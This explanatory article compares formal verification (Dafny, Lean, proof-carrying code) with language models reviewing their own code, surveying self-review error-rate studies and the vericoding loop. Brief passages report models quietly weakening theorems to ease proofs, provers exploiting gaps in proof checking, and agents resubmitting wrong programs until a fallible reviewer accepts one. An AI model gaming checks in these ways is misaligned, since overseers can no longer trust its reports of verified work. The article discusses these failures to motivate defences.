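# Formal verification as an alternative to model self-review for generated software and explanations

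## What are self-review and formal verification?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a precise written statement requires. Computer scientists have worked on the idea since the middle of the twentieth century, but for most of that time only a few specialists practised it, on programs where a mistake would have serious consequences. It has a new use now that large language models, the systems behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, write programs quickly and in quantity, and somebody has to decide whether to rely on those programs.

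That result usually has two parts. When a developer asks for a function that sorts invoices by due date, the model returns the function and a few paragraphs on how it works and why it is correct. Either part can be wrong while the other is right. The code may drop invoices without a date even though, according to the explanation, they go to the end of the list, or the code may be correct while the explanation describes a different program.

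In self-review, a model judges whether its own output is correct, without running or proving anything. It reads the program as text and writes a verdict with reasons. This is the quickest way to check the output, but nothing from outside the model informs the verdict, so a misreading of the task that caused a bug may well lead the model to approve the bug too. Approving wrong output is called false acceptance. A reviewer can also make the opposite error, false rejection, by rejecting correct output.

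Testing adds outside evidence by running the program on some inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A failure shows that the program is wrong, but passing tests don't rule out errors on untested inputs. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) described how programmers usually try a reasonable variety of cases, find that the program seems to work, and believe from then on that it always will.

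Formal verification deduces what must be true of a program's results from the program's text and the rules of the programming language, without running the program. The conclusion holds for every input that the stated assumptions allow, including inputs nobody thought to try.

### The maximum of two integers

A very small function is enough to show the parts. It takes two integers, a and b, and returns the larger one, r. A specification is a statement in a formal language of what a program must satisfy, and for this function it reads:

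r ≥ a, r ≥ b, and (r = a or r = b)

Each part of the formula rules out some incorrect functions. Without the part in brackets, a function that returned |a| + |b| would qualify, since that sum is never smaller than either number. Without r ≥ b, a function that always returned a would qualify. The formula doesn't specify how to compute r, so any method is acceptable if its results satisfy the formula.

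Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built in, sets this function as an exercise in its beginner's guide. One solution looks like this:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= a
  ensures r >= b
  ensures r == a || r == b
{
  if a >= b { return a; } else { return b; }
}
```

The lines that begin with `ensures` are postconditions, statements that must be true of the result whenever the function returns. The proof has two cases. If a ≥ b, the function returns a, so r = a. Then r ≥ a because the two are equal, and r ≥ b because a ≥ b. If a < b, the function returns b, and the same reasoning applies with a and b swapped. The proof covers every pair of integers, whereas testing every pair of 64-bit integers would take 2<sup>128</sup> tests, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

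Many functions also need a precondition, which states what the function may assume about its inputs. The Dafny guide gives the example of a function that takes x and y and returns x + y as "more" and x − y as "less", with the postcondition that less < x < more. The verifier rejects it because y could be zero or negative. If the programmer adds the precondition 0 < y, the same code passes, but any code that calls the function must then come with a proof that its y is positive.

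A specification can also be true but nearly useless. The guide gives the example of an absolute-value function whose only postcondition is that its result is at least zero. A verifier will accept the correct function, but it will also accept one that returns 0 for every input, because both satisfy the postcondition.

A proof also depends on assumptions about how the program will run. Suppose a model writes a function that finds the larger of two integers by subtraction, returning a if a − b > 0 and b otherwise. The function is easy to prove correct for mathematical integers, but it is wrong on a machine whose 32-bit integers wrap around on overflow. With a = 2,000,000,000 and b = −2,000,000,000, the difference is too large to store, so the machine gets −294,967,296 and the function returns b. Tests on everyday numbers would never reveal the error. In 1969, Hoare listed three ways a computer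 might handle overflow, gave a different axiom for each, and insisted that a proof applies only where the implementation of the language conforms to the axioms used in the proof. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean (the checker, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, and the hardware).

Two kinds of tool do the checking. Dafny turns a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides such formulas automatically. The programmer writes the specification and perhaps a few hints, and the solver attempts the rest of the proof. A failure can mean that the code is wrong or only that the solver could not find a proof, and according to the guide, it can be hard to tell which.

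A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, requires more work from its user. Definitions, programs and proofs are all written in one formal language, and the author of a proof, whether a person or a model, has to supply the argument, usually with help from automated search. In Lean, a small component called the kernel then checks the proof and accepts or rejects it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, describes the kernel as a minimal implementation of Lean's logic. The features that make Lean convenient to use are outside the kernel, so a bug in one of them may waste the user's time but should not get a false theorem accepted.

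### Trusting the checker instead of the author

Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, a lecture at the Collège de France, traces proofs about programs to three papers: Alan Turing's from 1949, Robert Floyd's from 1967 and Hoare's. Hoare contributed the notation P{Q}R, which verifiers still build on. It means that if the precondition P holds before program Q starts, the postcondition R holds when Q finishes. He added one axiom for assignments and a few rules for chaining statements and for loops, so that people could build a proof about a whole program from proofs about its lines.

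His worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. Start with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0; as long as y ≤ r, subtract y from r and add 1 to q. The proof takes twelve lines and rests on the observation that x = r + y × q holds before the loop and after every turn of it. When the loop stops, that equation still holds and r is smaller than y, which is what division with remainder means. But if y is 0 the loop never stops, and the theorem is true all the same, because P{Q}R concerns only runs that finish. Hoare pointed out himself that his rules gave no basis for proving termination. (Dafny does prove it by default.)

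Hoare presumably expected a program's author or a colleague to prove it correct. Nearly thirty years later, Necula and Lee at Carnegie Mellon University asked in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) how an operating system could safely run code from a stranger. A digital signature shows who sent the code, but that is little help if the sender is careless or malicious. They proposed that the sender prove the code safe, an approach Necula worked out in full in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997).

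The receiver first publishes a safety policy, for instance that the code may read only certain parts of memory. The producer writes the code, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends the code and proof together. The receiver then derives from the code the formula that must be proved, checks that the enclosed proof establishes it, and can run the program any number of times without further checks. Finding the proof may be slow and may need human help, but the producer does this only once. Checking the proof is quick, and Necula estimated that a naive version of his proof checker would fit in a couple of pages of code.

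The scheme does not depend on the producer's honesty or skill. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered code still has a valid proof and is therefore still safe. The scheme could also make code run faster. Necula's hand-written network packet filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in the standard system at the time, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran.

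Necula doubted that his method of producing proofs would scale to programs of realistic size, and he hoped for compilers that would emit a proof along with the machine code. The policies were also limited, since they ruled out certain kinds of damage but did not require the program to perform its intended task.

*Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) proposes almost the same arrangement with a language model in place of the stranger, and calls it proof-carrying code completions. The model's provider has large resources but need not be trusted, and the user does the checking on a laptop. The user picks a safety property from a list, such as "no file path may contain two dots in a row", which blocks the usual way of reaching files outside a folder. The tool attaches that property as a precondition to every operation that touches the file system. The model then has to write Dafny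 code in which each of those preconditions provably holds. If the verifier rejects the code, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five tries in all.

The team tried it on a function that adds a file name to a fixed folder path. GPT-4's ordinary Python version joined the two strings, so a file name like `../../etc/passwd` led out of the folder. Within the framework, GPT-4 produced Dafny code that verified at the first attempt, for about 3,350 tokens and eleven cents. To do this, GPT-4 gave the function a precondition that the file name contain no dangerous pattern, which is legitimate but leaves the caller to ensure that the precondition holds. The researchers translated the safety properties into preconditions by hand and confirmed that the code did what the task asked by reading it. The work is a sketch of a method with a single example. The user also has to trust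 Dafny's verifier and the solver behind it, which is much more software than Necula's couple of pages.

Proof assistants come closer to his ideal. Their designers follow what LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* calls the de Bruijn criterion, which requires the checker to be independent of whatever generated the proof. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) apply this to AI. The search for a proof can be as complex and unreliable as one likes, because confidence in the result rests on the kernel, which checks the proof. Lean's reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and describes extra checks against them. It also warns readers not to confuse whether a theorem has a valid proof, which is all the kernel checks, with what the theorem means.

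### Why the question has become practical

None of this mattered much to ordinary programmers while people wrote the code and other people read it. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 25 percent in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent in spring 2026. Google's engineers review that code afterwards. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code at Anthropic, its developer, in September 2026.

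It is harder to establish whether anybody reads all this. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) that AI agents had opened on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61 percent. Of the reviewed ones, 59 percent had only AI reviewers and 10 percent had only human reviewers. Human-written pull requests often went without review too. In the projects where the team could compare, 35 percent of them had no review, against 29 percent of the agents'. But reviewed human-written pull requests were more likely to have only human reviewers, at 25 percent against 8 percent for the agents'. Many of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent to fix or rerun something.

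People who review AI-generated code seem to work harder at it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Human review still happens, but it has become scarcer relative to the amount of code.

The shortage that held Necula back has eased because models now write proofs. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a compiler researcher describes how Claude Opus 4.6 took about four days to write a 7,800-line Rocq proof that one stage of a compiler is correct. A comparable proof had once taken the researcher several months by hand. The researcher wrote none of the proof code, but gave the model each new task and explained the reasoning in plain language when it got stuck. The change has gone further in mathematics.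 According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI had fully formulated its results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in Lean when it announced them. The blog adds that Lean began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct.

### The case as its advocates put it

Kleppmann (2025) makes the economic argument in *Prediction*. His example is seL4, an operating system core that researchers had formally verified by 2009. Its 8,700 lines of C code required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, or about 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of program. He argues that with so much work required, most companies were better off living with their bugs. If models write the proofs, verification becomes much cheaper. Models often make things up, but this does little harm here because the checker rejects invalid proofs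 and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it, and he expects programmers to stop looking at generated code, much as they don't look at the machine code a compiler produces.

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026), Leonardo de Moura, who designed Lean and so has a stake in the argument, argues that the volume of code is growing too fast for any of the older defences to keep up. Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library, survived two years of code review when people still wrote all the code. He thinks tests are no better against an attacker, who can study the test suite and plant a bug that it doesn't catch. He writes that "testing provides confidence. Proof provides a guarantee." He wants a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely, with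 the AI outside it. He also insists that the verifier be independent of the company that supplies the AI, because a single vendor for both would have a conflict of interest.

De Moura also writes that a proof cannot be gamed, which is true of the step from specification to program but not of the specification itself, as the absolute-value function that always returns 0 shows. The compiler researcher warns that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Kleppmann writes that once proving is automatic, the difficulty moves to defining the specification, though he adds that writing one is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. For some cases, De Moura suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification and having the model prove that its fast version gives the same results. This works well where such a program exists, but it hardly helps with the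 maximum of two integers, since the obvious program is already the fast one. For much other software, nobody has an obviously correct version to start from.

De Moura and Kleppmann both write about code and say little about the explanation that comes with it. Where they do mention ordinary language, they leave the translation to the model. De Moura suggests that the AI systems that generate verified code can also explain the specifications to people who do not read formal logic. Kleppmann imagines agents translating specifications to and from ordinary language, and he considers the risk of losing some subtleties manageable. A reader who cannot follow the formula would then have a machine-checked proof of it but would have to trust the model's explanation of what it means.

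## How reliable is a model's review of its own work?

Doubts about self-review go back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023), which reported that a model asked to reconsider an answer without outside feedback can change a right answer to a wrong one. Models have improved a great deal since then, and many later studies have measured how well they review work. The share of wrong programs that reviewers accept ranges from half to one in a hundred. Improvements in newer models explain part of that range. Much of the rest seems to depend on whether the reviewer also wrote the work, and on whether a model made the error naturally or an experimenter inserted it.

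### The same mistake in two places

To find out whether authorship matters by itself, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models identical mistakes in two positions. In one version the mistake was in the user's message. In the other it was at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model carried on from there. The problems ran from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Tsui's measure, the blind spot, compares how often the model still reached the right answer:

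blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. At that average, a model that corrected 80 percent of the user's mistakes would correct only about 28 percent of the same mistakes in its own reply. Adding the single word "Wait" after the faulty text cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models were evidently capable of correcting more of their own mistakes. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, because ordinary instruction datasets contain almost no examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake, while datasets generated by reasoning models contain many. Most leading models now have reasoning training, so their blind spot is probably smaller than 64.5 percent.

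The experiment also differs from self-review because the models had not made the errors and were not asked for a verdict. It measured whether they would interrupt themselves unprompted. Tsui separately collected mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Presenting these natural mistakes as someone else's therefore helped a little, but the models still missed most of them, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them.

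### How much a review is worth

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve problems from nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, school mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They then had models judge the solutions. The judge was sometimes the solver itself, sometimes another model from the same family, and sometimes a model from a different family.

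They argue that a reviewer's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. A better measure is how much more reliable the accepted answers are than the solver's answers in general:

gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. If the solver is right with frequency a, and the reviewer accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

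precision = at / (at + (1 − a)f)

Suppose a solver is right 80 percent of the time, and a reviewer accepts 95 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer accepts 76 of the 80 right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 76/86, or about 0.88, a gain of about 0.08 over the solver's 0.80. The reviewer's verdict is correct in 86 of 100 cases, but more than one in nine of the answers it accepts is wrong. Eliminating false rejections would raise the gain only to 0.09, while cutting false acceptance from 50 to 10 percent would raise it to 0.17, close to the maximum of 0.20.

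Self-verification produced the smallest gains, and models that solved more problems did not gain more from checking themselves. These stronger solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, though slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Reviewers were also more likely to accept wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. In the two Qwen model families where Lu and colleagues could compare versions before and after reasoning training, the training made models much better at solving problems but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

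One proposed explanation is that reasoning models already check themselves as they work. Qwen3 models did so in 96 percent of their outputs and DeepSeek models in 73 percent, compared with 1 or 2 percent for two older model families. A wrong answer from a reasoning model has usually passed one self-review already, so the errors left for a second review are harder to find.

Review also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku is far easier than solving one, whereas checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. None of the nine benchmarks included programs.

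### Models judging their own patches

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents judge their own patches. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software projects. A fresh copy of each model then read the task, the project and the finished patch, without running anything, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73 percent, but 35 percent of its patches worked. The average estimate was 77 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with an actual success rate of 22 percent, and 61 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 27 percent.

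If overconfidence were the only problem, a team could simply mark every estimate down. But the estimates hardly separated good patches from bad ones. Given one working patch and one failing patch at random, the reviewers rated the working one higher only 51 to 58 percent of the time, and tossing a coin would manage 50. (With 100 tasks the margins of error are wide.)

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, helped somewhat. In one case, a patch that later failed added a field to a list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 percent chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that a later step would leave the new field out of the output, and gave it 25 percent. Across all tasks, the bug-hunting instruction reduced the share of failing patches that received a confident estimate of success from 72 to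 45 percent. For the GPT model, however, it lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally, so they were no better at distinguishing the two.

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives newer models a harder test. The team searched 35 open-source projects for changes that had passed review but were found to contain a defect, typically about three months later. They gave agents the original task without mentioning the defect, and counted how often the agent both completed the task and avoided the defect. Three models then reviewed and repaired their finished work, using the review commands built into Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The counts below are out of 212 tasks.

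| Model | Task completed, before review | Task completed, after review | Also free of the later defect, before | Also free of the later defect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 179 | 148 | 39 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 165 | 145 | 52 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 127 | 121 | 36 | 39 |

When the models reviewed their own code, they found real defects they had missed while writing it, and Claude Opus 5's code improved considerably. They also broke code that had worked. GPT-5.6 Sol did better when the original request simply asked it to think about unstated edge cases. That raised its defect-free total from 39 to 67, and it completed only four fewer tasks.

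Most of the defects remained after every kind of prompting, although the models could fix them. When Patel and colleagues described the defect, Claude Opus 5 repaired it in 91.5 percent of cases. In one task the agent had to reorder operations in a Python library, and the reordered code read a user's data twice when the data could be read only once. All eleven models in the main experiment missed this problem, which takes one line to fix. Claude Code and Codex can run programs as well as read them, so this test was more generous than strict self-review.

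Models do better when they know what kind of fault to look for. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports an experiment on 89 programs written by AI models, each with a security vulnerability proved by Z3, an SMT solver. The models were given their own programs and asked to look for vulnerabilities. They recognised 70 of the 89 programs (79 percent) as vulnerable, so they could often see a weakness that they had failed to avoid while writing. But because every program was vulnerable, a reviewer that flagged all of them would have scored 100 percent. The experiment did not measure how often the models wrongly flag safe programs.

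### Reviewing code by other authors

Models have a much better record of reviewing code they did not write, and that record has improved quickly. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), the best of eight judges, GPT-4-turbo, passed half of the wrong programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five later models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that they mostly made the opposite mistake. They often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix.

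In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated that study in November 2026 with six current models, and began by checking the answer key. One of the three benchmarks included tests that its checking code never ran, so any program that loaded had passed. Farrag ran the tests, searched for further counterexamples, and found defects in 79 supposedly correct programs that had survived a first audit. In one round of that search, a reviewing model had already named the defect in 29 of the 39 programs that proved faulty. With the original answer key, those verdicts would have counted as reviewer mistakes.

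On the corrected labels, the six models accepted 1.0 percent of buggy programs and rejected 3.7 percent of correct ones. With a prompt that also asked for an explanation and a fix, the figures were 0.8 and 5.9 percent. Farrag calculates that with the simpler prompt, reviewers given 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, would reject 9.9 of the buggy ones and 3.3 of the 90 correct ones. In the gain formula, this raises a solver accuracy of 0.90 to a precision of about 0.999, which is close to the largest possible gain. For a team that writes short functions and has no proofs, this is a very good filter, and the earlier results give no reason to dismiss it.

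The bugs in these programs were mostly planted, though, and the programs were short and self-contained. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) includes both planted and natural bugs, so the two can be compared. Twelve models reviewed circuit designs written in the hardware language Verilog, and simulation showed which designs were correct. Most of the faulty designs were failed attempts by code-writing models. Eleven of the reviewers missed at most 3.5 percent of the bugs, but they rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct designs.

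For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a natural bug and an artificial one, such as a swapped operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6 percent) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8 percent). Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is conspicuous, whereas a model's own bug is in code generated to look right. If the same ratio applied to Farrag's programs, the 1 percent miss rate would become about 3 percent. This is a rough guess because circuits differ from Python functions, but it suggests that experiments with planted bugs overstate the reviewer's reliability.

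The format of the request also affects a model's accuracy. Mahmud's standard request had the model give its verdict before its reason, and in 15 cases a model then worked through the design in its explanation and contradicted its verdict. Putting the reason first and asking the model to trace the design step by step raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70 to 86 percent, mostly by reducing false rejections. Accuracy changed little for models that already reason at length.

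False rejections waste developers' time, and they can also break working code if somebody acts on them. Farrag ran the 121 fixes that reviewers had proposed for programs still classed as correct after all the checks, and 35 of them failed the tests or did not run. Such fixes may partly explain why the agents that reviewed their own patches broke working code.

### Training models to check themselves

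Self-review can also improve through training. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small Qwen models for correct verdicts on their own answers to mathematics problems, but not for solving the problems. They then tested the models as judges of another model's solutions. The accuracy of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 45.6 to 62.3 percent. When the same model was trained to produce better answers instead, its accuracy as a judge was 46.0 percent.

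The contrast was much weaker for the largest of the three, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy at judging solutions rose from 64.5 to 69.5 percent with training in verification, and to 68.8 percent with training in solving. Even the best of these reviewers misjudged three solutions in ten. The models trained in verification also became about as good at solving problems as models trained for that purpose, usually with much shorter reasoning.

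Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, studied models that repeatedly check their own work. Eight models of up to 120 billion parameters answered questions, judged their answers, and revised any they thought wrong, starting from the first faulty step. Across all rounds, they flagged 75.7 percent of wrong answers and accepted 74.9 percent of correct ones. In later rounds they became much worse at recognising correct answers, so they might discard a correct answer that they had flagged earlier.

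The process still did more good than harm. It corrected 10.8 percent of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9 percent of the initially correct ones wrong. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments of their own work remain the bottleneck and recommend training models specifically for that task.

### Why a one percent error rate is not a guarantee

Even if training and better models reduce the false acceptance rate to 1 percent for long, real programs too, a model's review would still provide a different kind of assurance from a proof.

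An error rate is an average over a sample, so a developer cannot tell from it how likely the reviewer is to miss a particular bug. That chance may be close to zero or close to one. The error rate can also change with the sample, as it did between Mahmud's artificial and natural bugs. For self-review, the relevant sample is the bugs that the model itself tends to write, and Lu and colleagues found that models are especially lenient towards those. Even when a coding agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs Farrag had it review, the 95 percent confidence interval for its false acceptance rate still reached 2.4 percent.

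Asking a model to review its work again catches fewer bugs than it would if the reviews were independent, because some bugs are harder to see than others. If a reviewer misses bugs with probability p, then k independent reviews all miss a bug with probability p<sup>k</sup>, so three reviews with a 1 percent miss rate would let through one bug in a million. But if a reviewer always misses 0.9 percent of bugs and misses each of the rest one time in a thousand, its average miss rate is still about 1 percent, yet three reviews let through 0.9 percent of bugs, roughly nine thousand times as many as the formula predicts.

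Real reviewers look more like this second case. Mahmud asked three commercial models for five verdicts on each design and took the majority, which left their accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.3 percentage points. Random errors would mostly have cancelled out. Farrag's data include 167 rejections of supposedly correct programs for which the same reviewer gave a second verdict, and only 28 of those became acceptances. These reviewers rejected just 11 to 16 percent of such programs overall, so independent second verdicts would have reversed most of the 167. (Some of the programs did have real defects, which would account for part of the agreement.)

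Using different models helps, but their errors overlap too much to estimate the combined error rate by multiplying the individual rates. There was only one design on which all twelve of Mahmud's reviewers failed, and its specification did not match the reference design. But when Kaddour and colleagues took a majority vote of three models from different companies, it did no better than the best single model. They also asked the three models to predict, before any work began, whether each task would succeed. The models agreed in 87 percent of cases, and the shared prediction was right in only 13 percent of those.

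The error rate also applies only if nobody selects programs according to the reviewer's verdicts. If an agent cannot solve a task and keeps submitting new wrong programs, each with a 1 percent chance of passing, the odds are about even that one will pass within 70 attempts. An agent told to revise its work until the reviewer has no objections will do this without anyone intending it. Lu and colleagues' formula shows that, on average, the accuracy of the answers accepted in such a loop approaches the reviewer's precision. But on a task that the agent never gets right, every accepted program is wrong. An author who wants to get a bad program accepted can do better than random attempts by learning which faults the reviewer tends to overlook. Repeated attempts cannot get a false statement past a sound proof checker, because a false statement has no valid proof.

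## How is a proof written by a model checked?

A proof checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. But checkers are programs too, and in the summer of 2026 people found several bugs that made Lean's kernel unsound. How reliable a checked proof is depends on what the checker does with it and what else has to work correctly.

### Turning a program into formulas

The formulas that Dafny passes to its SMT solver are called verification conditions. If all of them are true, the program meets its specification. A generator can derive them by working backwards from the postcondition, replacing r with the value the program returns and adding the condition of each branch as an assumption.

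For the maximum function, the postcondition is r ≥ a, r ≥ b, and (r = a or r = b). When a ≥ b, the function returns a, so a takes the place of r:

a ≥ b ⇒ (a ≥ a and a ≥ b and (a = a or a = b))

When a < b, the function returns b:

a < b ⇒ (b ≥ a and b ≥ b and (b = a or b = b))

The arrow means "implies". The program itself has dropped out, and only arithmetic remains.

An SMT solver proves a formula by searching for numbers that would make it false and establishing that none exist. For the branch that returns a, the solver looks for numbers with a ≥ b for which some part of the right-hand side fails, meaning that a < a, a < b, or a differs from both a and b. No number is smaller than itself or different from itself, and a < b contradicts a ≥ b, so no such numbers exist and the formula holds for all integers. For the branch that returns b, the solver looks for numbers with a < b for which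 b < a, b < b, or b differs from both a and b. These are impossible for the same reasons.

If the model had written the comparison backwards, the function would return a when a ≤ b. The condition for that branch would include a ≤ b ⇒ a ≥ b, which the solver could refute with a = 0 and b = 1. The function fails on that same input, so the programmer gets a test case along with the rejection.

Some verification conditions come from the programming language, not from the specification. Verus, a verifier for programs in the language Rust, requires a proof that arithmetic on machine integers stays within range. For the version of the maximum function that subtracts b from a, with 32-bit integers, the extra condition is

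−2<sup>31</sup> ≤ a − b < 2<sup>31</sup>

and the pair a = 2,000,000,000 and b = −2,000,000,000 violates it. Verus would therefore reject the program that was easy to prove correct for mathematical integers.

Loops are harder, because nobody knows in advance how many times a loop will run. The author has to supply an invariant, a statement that holds before the loop and after every turn of it. In Hoare's program for dividing x by y, the invariant was x = r + y × q, and it leads to three conditions:

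- Before the loop, r = x and q = 0, so x = x + y × 0 must hold.
- If x = r + y × q and y ≤ r, then x = (r − y) + y × (q + 1) must hold after one more turn.
- If x = r + y × q and the loop has stopped because y > r, then the postcondition must hold, namely x = r + y × q and r < y.

Multiplying out the middle condition makes the two extra y's cancel, and the other two conditions are immediate. But the only information the solver receives about the loop is the invariant and the fact that the loop has stopped. If a model writes the same program without the invariant, the solver has only y > r, which is not enough to prove x = r + y × q, so the verifier rejects the program even though it is correct.

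A solver can also fail to prove a true formula. No procedure can decide every statement about whole numbers that involves multiplying unknowns, so solvers rely on rules of thumb and time limits. According to slides from Lean's developers, Z3, the solver behind Dafny and Verus, found thousands of defects at Microsoft, but proofs about whole programs were brittle and broke after small edits to the code. De Moura, who had also created Z3, designed Lean to combine this kind of automation with proofs that people build interactively.

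### Checking a written proof

In Lean, a proof is an object that a program can inspect, as it can a number or a list. Each proposition is a type, and the proofs of the proposition are the members of that type, an idea that Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* calls "propositions as types". A proof of "A and B" is a pair made up of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* uses a very short theorem as an example, and one way to prove it is this:

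```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun pair => ⟨pair.right, pair.left⟩
```

The first line states that for any propositions A and B, "A and B" implies "B and A". The second line is the proof, a function that takes a pair and returns it in the opposite order.

The kernel works out the type of that function and compares it with the statement. The input is a proof of A ∧ B, so its left part is a proof of A and its right part is a proof of B. Putting the right part first gives a proof of B ∧ A. The function therefore has the type A ∧ B → B ∧ A, which matches the statement, and the kernel accepts it. If the function had not swapped the pair, its type would have been A ∧ B → A ∧ B, and the kernel would have rejected the proof. The kernel never has to search for an argument, because the proof contains all of it.

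Some steps require the kernel to calculate. The course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* show that Lean's automatic proof of 2 + 2 = 4 amounts to a short instruction to evaluate that test and confirm that the answer is true. A short proof can therefore take a long time to check. The notes also explain that the compiler leaves proofs out of the finished program, so they don't slow it down.

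People and models usually write tactics rather than writing these objects directly. Lean's reference manual describes tactics as commands that build the object for the kernel to check. One tactic, `grind`, uses techniques from SMT solvers and can prove the swap theorem in one word. So Lean can automate much of what Dafny does, but its automation produces a proof that a simpler program can check, whereas Dafny's users have to trust the solver's answer.

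### The vericoding loop

Vericoding means having a model write both a program and the proof that it meets a given specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, set up the process for Dafny, Verus and Lean. One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of zeros and ones. The specification defines what counts as a valid list and which number a list stands for. It then requires that the result be a valid list and stand for the sum of the two inputs. The file has gaps where the program and the proof belong, and the rest runs as a loop:

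1. The model receives the file and writes text for the gaps, including any auxiliary facts it wants to prove along the way.
2. A script puts this text into the original file, which leaves the specification as it was.
3. The script screens the text for known ways of bypassing the proof and runs the verifier on the file.
4. If the file passes both checks, the task is complete. Otherwise the error messages go back to the model, which tries again.

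The screening is necessary because provers sometimes exploit gaps in the checking instead of proving what the specification requires.

Bursuc and colleagues gave each model five attempts at most tasks and ten at a difficult set about very large integers. Between attempts the model could change the program as well as the proof, even if only to make the proof easier. This is legitimate, since any program that meets the specification is acceptable, but a model that cannot prove a fast algorithm correct can switch to a slow one if the specification doesn't mention speed. Some of the Lean tasks also came with ordinary tests, which the script ran only after the proof had passed. The model never saw the tests, because it could otherwise have written a program to fit them.

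Success rates ranged from 27 percent in Lean to 82 percent in Dafny, so many runs ended without a proof. A run without a proof does not show that the program is wrong, because the model may have failed to find the invariant or the solver may have run out of time. The specification may also contradict itself, in which case no program can satisfy it. If the solver reports numbers that seem to break a condition, the programmer can run the program on them to check. In Lean, the model can try to prove that the program violates the specification, which would settle the question. If neither check settles it, the team knows only that five attempts produced no proof.

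A verifier may reject many right answers, but it should never accept a wrong one. If f, the share of wrong answers accepted, is 0, then the precision is 1, however many right answers the verifier rejects. A weak prover therefore makes a team discard usable programs, but it doesn't cause the team to accept programs that violate the specification. This holds only if f is 0, which depends on the trusted base.

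### What has to be right

The trusted base differs between the two kinds of tool mainly in how they decide that a proof is valid.

| What has to be right | Dafny | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| The decision that the proof is valid | The generator of verification conditions and the SMT solver | Lean's logic and the kernel |
| Statements that need no proof | Any axiom or assumption in the program | Three standard axioms and any that the author adds |
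| The translation into machine code | Dafny's compiler and the compiler for the language it translates into | Lean's compiler and a C compiler |
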